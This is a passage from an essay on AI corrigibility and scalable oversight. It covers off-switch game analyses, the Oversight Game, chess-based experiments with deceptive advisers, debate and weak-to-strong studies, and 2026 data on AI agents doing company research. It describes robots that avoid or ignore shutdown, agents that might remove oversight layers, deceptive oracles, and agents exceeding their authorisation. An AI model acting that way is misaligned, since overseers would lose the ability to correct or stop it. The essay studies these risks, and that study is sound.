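In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest, while a safe alternative is worth 1 to everyone. The robot is uncertain which kind of person it is serving. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer's sign error also makes the robot value the action at +54 for the people it harms. A robot with this error rates the action above the alternative for everybody. It is still uncertain about the person, but nothing the person does could change its choice.

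In 5 per cent of cases, a faulty robot meets someone it will harm, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the arrangement has a negative expected value whatever orders people give. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

The same thing can happen in the simpler game. Suppose the robot estimates p at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts because it calculates that acting will yield 9.8 on average, but the true average is 2. Deferring to the person would have yielded an average of 5.5.

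This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given its evidence. Carey argues that designers can't rely on that assumption, because a machine can't reason about every possible world and set of values, and the shortcuts it uses instead may contain errors.

Carey also describes a case in which the trial period fails. A robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good one repeatedly, predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. It then performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

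### Building in acceptance

The alternative is to make the machine stop when told to, whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it starts doing anything else. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

A machine that always accepts correction will sometimes accept a mistaken one. In the bottom row of the table, deferring loses 0.4 per decision, but if the robot's 0.99 should have been 0.6, deferring gains 3.5. A person who thinks there is more than about a 10 per cent chance of that much overconfidence should therefore insist on the switch, even if they expect the machine to be right nearly every time. So a person can be justified in having the authority to stop a machine without being better than it at the task. Somebody still has to decide who may use the switch, so that the toddler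 can't, and what counts as a safe stop for a machine such as an aeroplane in flight.

Getting a capable machine to keep the switch is harder. Carey goes through several attempts:

- If the machine must obey at the switch but can avoid situations where anyone can use it, a faulty machine will avoid them.
- If the designer offers a large reward for shutting down, a machine that works properly will shut down too, and nobody gets anything from it.
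- If the designer compensates the machine for shutdown with exactly what it expected to gain by continuing, it has no reason to resist at the switch. But it will still avoid the switch for any small benefit, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

This third method is called utility indifference. A designer could add a rule that the machine must defer whenever it is indifferent, but the compensation always makes it indifferent, so it would defer about everything and have no autonomy.

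*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another method, which is to build a machine that behaves as though nobody will ever switch it off. Some common learning algorithms already do this, because they assume they will always follow their best policy in future. Such a machine has no reason to sabotage its off switch, but it also has no reason to protect the switch or to include one in any machine it builds.

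Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code people could verify, so it would still work if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or evade it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't show how to do it.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different goal for the robot, which is to preserve people's ability to reach their own goals, whatever those are. In simple models, such a robot asks for confirmation to allow for human error and avoids overwhelming people with options. It also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The robot would still have this reason to accept commands as it learned what a particular person wanted. But the approach depends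 on the designers having described people and their abilities correctly, so Carey's objection applies here too.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave a finished AI agent unchanged and add a layer that controls when it can act. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Otherwise the agent does what it planned. The off-switch game is a special case with one decision, in which the person always oversees and can only permit the action or stop it.

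Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one situation, while both sides otherwise behave as before. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the person worse off either. So whenever acting would be worse for the person than asking, the agent prefers to ask.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the game has a particular structure, known as a Markov potential game, which lets us write

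agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the person's behaviour,

person's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour.

If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the shared part must have risen, because the agent can't affect the other part of its own value. The person gains the same amount from the shared part, but their total value could still fall if the remaining part fell by more. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call "ask-burden", rules this out by requiring that the remaining part of the person's value never falls when the agent stops asking.

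They consider this natural, since answering questions takes effort and a person has no obvious reason to want more of them if the results are the same. But the parent who wanted to choose the chess move personally is a counterexample, as is a citizen who wants a vote even when it won't change the result. For such people, the theorem holds only if the shared part includes the value of being asked, which means somebody must have included it in the agent's rewards.

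The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person identical rewards. The theorem is then true but almost empty, because anything that benefits one of them benefits the other by definition. If the rewards differ slightly, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A change that benefits the agent can then cost the person up to

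4κ / (1 − γ).

With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this is 40. In Overman and Bayati's simulation, the penalty was 50 for a safety violation and 0.1 for asking a question, so a loss of 40 would be large.

In that simulation, the researchers trained an agent to cross a grid of 225 squares and then declared a quarter of the open squares forbidden. The agent and a simulated person shared a reward that penalised forbidden squares, questions and oversight. The person knew which moves were safe but not which were useful, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the agent asked the person when it was close to forbidden squares, the person oversaw it there, and violations fell to zero. The agent still reached its destination, but by a less efficient route.

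This is encouraging because the simulated person contributed without knowing how to do the task. But they had a complete list of forbidden squares, and a complete list of prohibitions is much easier to write for a grid than for a company's accounts. The person and the agent also needed somewhere to practise where entering a forbidden square did no real harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that if people know much less than the agent and their only safe correction is to stop the work, the agent may learn that asking gets nothing done, and ask less.

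The arrangement also requires that the agent can't remove the layer around it. In the simulation it couldn't, because it could only act or ask. A more capable agent might have other options, and as with Carey's robot that avoids its own off switch, the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

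## Whether people can supervise work they could not do themselves

In the Oversight Game, the simulated person could supervise an agent without knowing the route because they had a complete list of forbidden squares. A finance director who asks an AI agent to reorganise her company's accounts has no such list, so she has to judge the work itself, and she may be using the agent because nobody on her staff could do the job. Barak and Edelman thought such supervision could still work, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

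### Verifying a checkmate and judging a position

Suppose an engine announces that White can force checkmate in three moves. To keep the arithmetic simple, let White have 30 legal moves at each turn and Black have three. A player looking for the mate without help might have to consider

30 × 3 × 30 × 3 × 30 = 243,000

sequences. A player checking the engine's answer already knows what White will do at each point, so only Black's replies multiply, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 sequences to follow. Each must end with Black's king under attack and unable to escape. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm this, including someone who would never have found the first move.

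Checking is easy here because the engine can give a response to every move Black might make and the person can recognise checkmate. Even when both conditions hold, a long answer can be impractical to check. If Black has three possible replies at every turn, a forced mate in 20 moves has 3¹⁹ sequences, or about 1.2 billion.

The problem is worse when the answer doesn't lead to a result that people can easily recognise. An engine might recommend a quiet queen move because it will leave Black's bishop with no good squares. Ten moves later neither side has won anything, and judging whether White is better off takes much the same skill as choosing the move. A weaker player can follow the reasons for the move and find them plausible, but might find the reasons for a different move just as plausible.

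Most jobs people give to machines include both kinds of work. The finance director can check that the new accounts balance much faster than she could prepare them, but she has no similarly quick way to check that the new structure will still suit the company in five years, which may be the part she most needed help with.

A second machine can help a person check a long answer. If the director were checking the mate in 20, she could ask another engine for Black's best reply, ask the first engine to respond, and continue until the game ended. She would then have to follow one sequence of 39 moves instead of a billion sequences. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems in this way, by having two systems debate each other and then judging the result. The rules of chess decide who won, but in a debate about the structure of a company, a person has to choose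 between the two arguments.

### Advice that might be deceptive

In the examples so far, the engine's advice was meant to help. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which it might not be. The paper defines an oracle as an AI that can only send and receive messages. A player would receive advice from an oracle much stronger than both players. At the start of the game, chance would decide whether the advice was designed to make the player win or lose, and the player would know only the odds of each.

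The odds would be bad enough that always ignoring the oracle was better than always obeying it. A player could therefore benefit only by telling good advice from bad. Some invented numbers show how much skill this takes. Let the player win half the time with their own moves, 90 per cent of the time with honest advice and 10 per cent with deceptive advice. If the player rejects a fraction f of honest advice and a fraction d of deceptive advice, and the chance that the oracle is honest is p, consulting it is worthwhile when

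p(1 − f) > (1 − p)(1 − d).

| Honest advice rejected | Deceptive advice rejected | Chance of honesty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

A player who rejects good and bad advice equally often is no better off than one who accepts all of it. The more reliably the player can tell good advice from bad, the less trustworthy the oracle needs to be.

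A deceptive oracle would try to make bad moves look good, which requires an understanding of how people see the board as well as of chess. Because the best move may look absurd to the player, Miller and colleagues suggest that an honest oracle might have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong. They also point out that a deceptive oracle can say anything an honest one can.

They wanted machine learning to find the best strategies for both oracles and for the player receiving the advice. The main result would be how likely honesty has to be before the player stops ignoring the oracle. A figure of 40 per cent would be worse news than 20 per cent for people hoping to use a powerful AI as an adviser.

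Someone who can't evaluate advice at all may still be right to follow it. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of N doors, and only an oracle knows which one. A guess succeeds with probability 1/N, which is 10 per cent with ten doors, so the player should then follow an oracle that has a 15 per cent chance of being honest. Similarly, a person who knows almost nothing about a problem may depend on a machine they have good reason to distrust.

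### Deception Chess

Members of the discussion site LessWrong tried a version of this in 2023 with people as the advisers. Yudkowsky had suggested the experiment to test whether people could get AI systems they couldn't trust to solve the problem of making AI safe. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. Alex, whose US rating was estimated at 800 to 900, played the engine Komodo 12 at a level that the organiser, Zane, put at 1200 to 1300. Zane and two others, all rated about 1500 to 1600, gave advice in an online chat. Zane was honest and the other two wanted Alex to lose, but Alex didn't know which adviser was honest.

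Alex won the game. Based on the midpoint of each rating estimate, the Elo formula predicts that a player in Alex's position would score about one point in 11 games without help. But after the game, Alex thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the honest person was someone who was not.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves and didn't need to identify the honest adviser to win. Alex reported recognising many good moves that would otherwise never have come to mind. Alex also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, which made sense because at least one of them was honest. A person who consults three copies of one AI system can't assume that any of them is honest.

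The deceivers also made mistakes. Aphyer, the one Alex trusted most, planned to give good advice until near the end of the game and then betray Alex, but Komodo played so badly that the game was over before he had the chance. Aphyer also invented a danger to Alex's queen to prevent what he thought was the best move. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real and that his lie had probably saved Alex from a serious blunder. Zane recommended a sound pawn advance that would have simplified the game to a win, but everybody found it too suspicious to play.

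In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost. Short of time, he took one deceiver's advice to capture a rook in the corner, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Afterwards, he said he had been sure that this deceiver was lying, and he identified the other once he learned that there were two. Recognizing the deceivers wasn't enough for him to choose good moves, whereas the first player had won despite misjudging the advisers.

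Readers disagreed about how much the second game showed. The player, who was unfamiliar with chess notation, twice misunderstood which move his advisers meant, and he felt rushed throughout. Some readers saw these as flaws in the experiment. Others replied that we should expect confusion and haste when people rely on advisers who know far more than they do, and that a good honest adviser would have to anticipate them. The second view is stronger if the goal is to predict how real supervision would go. But a loss caused by misread notation is weak evidence about whether a person who understood the advice could have judged it.

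Zane found the result of the first game hopeful, but cautioned that the skill gap was small and that a deceptive AI might have many more chances to mislead a person and would need to succeed only once. Alex doubted that the method would work with a larger gap. Aphyer suggested that social deception may be one of the last skills at which AI surpasses people, because people seem specialised for it. Zane never organised a third game, so the series has one win and one loss, under different conditions.

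A related exercise, *AI debate*, let LessWrong readers question the advisers. It presents two positions, with one person writing the parts of both an honest AI and a deceptive one. For the first position, readers saw a fixed exchange of arguments. Three of them, with ratings of about 2100, 1900 and 1450 on different scales, all chose the deceptive side's move. The author conceded that the two moves were fairly close in strength. But the third reader had first favoured the honest side, and switched because that side's main line was too long to check.

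In the second position, the same reader questioned both sides at length and bluffed about rejecting both recommendations, then trusted the deceptive side with 75 per cent confidence. The pawn move it recommended took White from the equivalent of two pawns ahead to two pawns behind. Even after being told the answer and looking six moves ahead, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning.

The exercise's author thought that asking the honest side about either of the deceiver's weak points would have exposed the disagreement. But the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. The author noted that the right move depends on specific sequences of moves that the reader can't follow, and that both sides can appeal equally well to general principles.

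### Learning a machine's reasons

People could also become better supervisors by learning the concepts a machine uses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, so it may use some concepts that no person has thought of.

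The researchers began by looking for concepts inside the program. They represented each concept as a direction, v, in the space of numbers that the network computes when it evaluates a position. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations, so the researchers took the line it preferred and lines it rejected, and looked for a direction satisfying

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ for its activity along a rejected one. In words, the concept should be present more strongly in the plan that AlphaZero chose. The method favours directions that use few of the network's features, so that each one captures a single idea.

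They then discarded most of the candidates. One test was whether a second AI could learn a concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. Kim (2023), one of the researchers, says in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that they filtered out 96 per cent. They also kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

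In the lessons, each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally chose moves in new positions involving the same concepts. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words, partly because they found them hard to name without oversimplifying them. In one example, AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would continue attacking Black's exposed king. This plan is the only way to keep White's advantage. In another, AlphaZero gives up its queen for two lesser pieces to gain lasting control of the position.

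After the lessons, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often. Kim says all of them improved, some significantly, although there were concepts that none of them learned. The published paper says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement". The study compared each of the four players only with their own earlier score, so ordinary practice could account for part of the improvement.

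This is good evidence that people can learn some of a machine's reasons even when nobody can state them. But the conditions were very favourable. The researchers had already removed the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, and the pupils were among the best in the world at the task. Kim, who is not a chess champion, spent hours or even days trying to understand one example.

The experiment measured how often a grandmaster agreed with AlphaZero, so a better score meant that the grandmaster had become more like the machine, but a supervisor needs to know when to disagree with it. Understanding why AlphaZero retreats its queen may help, because someone who knows the purpose of a plan can notice when a position doesn't suit it. The experiment didn't test this.

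### Non-experts, debates and weaker models

Researchers have run similar tests with language models. One design, called sandwiching, uses tasks that specialists can do but that neither non-specialists nor the model can do reliably alone. The non-specialists try to get good answers out of the model, and researchers compare the results with the specialists' answers. This lets researchers study the problem before machines surpass everyone.

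*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) reports an early trial with two sets of difficult questions, one testing academic and professional knowledge and the other testing understanding of long passages under a time limit. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than either the model alone or people without it. They achieved this complementarity through ordinary conversation, with no special method. The models of 2022 made many errors that a careful layperson could notice, but in Xu and colleagues' 2026 study of a stronger model, people gained mainly by copying it.

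In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models that had read a story debate different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent with no debate, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, against 48. The debaters could show the judge quotations from the story that a program had verified. So the judges lacked information more than ability, and a verified quotation is much like the forced checkmate, because anybody can see what it establishes. A chess reader who is given a 12-move sequence also has the evidence, but can't evaluate it.

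In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of a human supervisor. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled training examples, and the much stronger GPT-4 was trained on those labels, mistakes included. On language tasks, the best method produced a model that performed about as well as GPT-3.5, well above its teacher but below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels. GPT-4 already had most of the skill it needed, and the labels mainly showed which task to apply it to. This is encouraging for people who want to supply only the objective. But their labels must be right often enough to identify the intended task, and a strong model may also learn any consistent mistakes in them.

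A more recent study measured how supervision fares as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and gave both sides Elo ratings. They had language models of different strengths play four games of this kind, then estimated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, would succeed against a system 400 points above the first:

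| Contest | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They come from fitted curves and from games where the stronger side tries to win, so they would be too pessimistic for a system that cooperates. The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the form of supervision matters a lot. Still, none of the four is reliable enough for an important decision, and in chess 400 points is less than half the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish.

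### Supervision inside AI companies

AI companies are a good place to see how this works in practice, because their researchers now give much of their own work to AI agents. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which have commercial reasons to present their systems as capable and well supervised.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. This division of work is close to what the "bigger game" argument recommends.

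People also step in during the work, so the division isn't complete. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

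This statistic would be more useful if it separated the kinds of intervention. A researcher who corrects a bug is catching an error, one who mentions that a dataset is out of date is supplying private information, and one who says the experiment no longer matters is changing the objective. Better agents should need fewer corrections and reminders, but people could still change the objective no matter how good the agents are.

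Supervision also has to cover more work than before. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher with an average share of that work would have about 19 minutes to review each hour of it if they did nothing else, and less than two and a half minutes if they spent an hour a day on review. That researcher is in the same position as the principal with ten advisers, whose best choice was to look at a small fraction of what each one proposed.

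Users of agents elsewhere seem to respond in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Apparently they were watching for trouble instead of approving every action. That may be better supervision, since someone who approves hundreds of harmless steps tends to stop reading them. But it works only if the observer can recognise trouble in time, and in 2026 some agents went beyond what people had authorised them to do.

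The people in charge kept the power to stop the work. In August, after finding signs that its new model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. The computing power allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction, according to OpenAI. So the company could restrict a particular model quickly, but the total research computing in the workloads it analysed hardly changed.

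### Who chooses the research

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into types of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This fits the claim that people choose the direction. But OpenAI measured the amount of text the agents produced, and a decision can be very short. An agent that writes 50 pages of code and one sentence recommending the next experiment has done almost no planning by this measure, even if the researcher always follows the recommendation.

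Anthropic measures something closer to control, and reports a faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its models led, so a person would have to check a sample of the ratings to know how far to trust them. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, since one describes what the agents wrote and the other who led the work.

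Independent evidence suggests that agents were still weak at deciding what makes research worthwhile. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the studies with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar result.

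This supports the idea that people can leave the technical work to machines and still contribute something the machines lack. But the judges had spent months on the same questions, could do the research themselves, and had better research judgment than the machines. We can't tell from two case studies whether a manager without that experience would have rejected the same papers or accepted them because the code worked.

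OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, while OpenAI says it should work under human supervision. Both could be true, since the system might choose the questions and people might approve them, as a head of department approves a junior colleague's plan.

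People would not necessarily lose control of the objective by letting a machine choose research directions. Choosing a direction is partly a forecast about which experiments will succeed, and under the delegation argument, people can already defer to machines on forecasts. Suppose 20 per cent of the directions that people choose lead to a useful result, compared with 30 per cent of those a machine chooses. A company that left the choice to its staff would give up a third of its useful results, and would probably hand the choice to a machine if its rivals did. People could still define what counts as useful. They might, for example, reject a promising training method because it would make the resulting model harder to monitor.

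The current data therefore fit two explanations equally well. People may be setting research priorities because it is their role to decide what the research is for, or because agents aren't yet good at it. The rapid growth in delegated work makes the second explanation at least a large part of the reason, since companies have handed over coding and running experiments as soon as agents could do them adequately. If it is the only reason, people will also hand over setting priorities once agents can do that adequately, which would resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

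People would still have to decide which results are worth having and which risks are acceptable, since a machine's success rate doesn't settle either question. But a manager can reject the method that makes models harder to monitor only if she knows it has this effect. If she can't work this out herself, she needs an adviser who will tell her, or a test she can interpret without being able to do the research.
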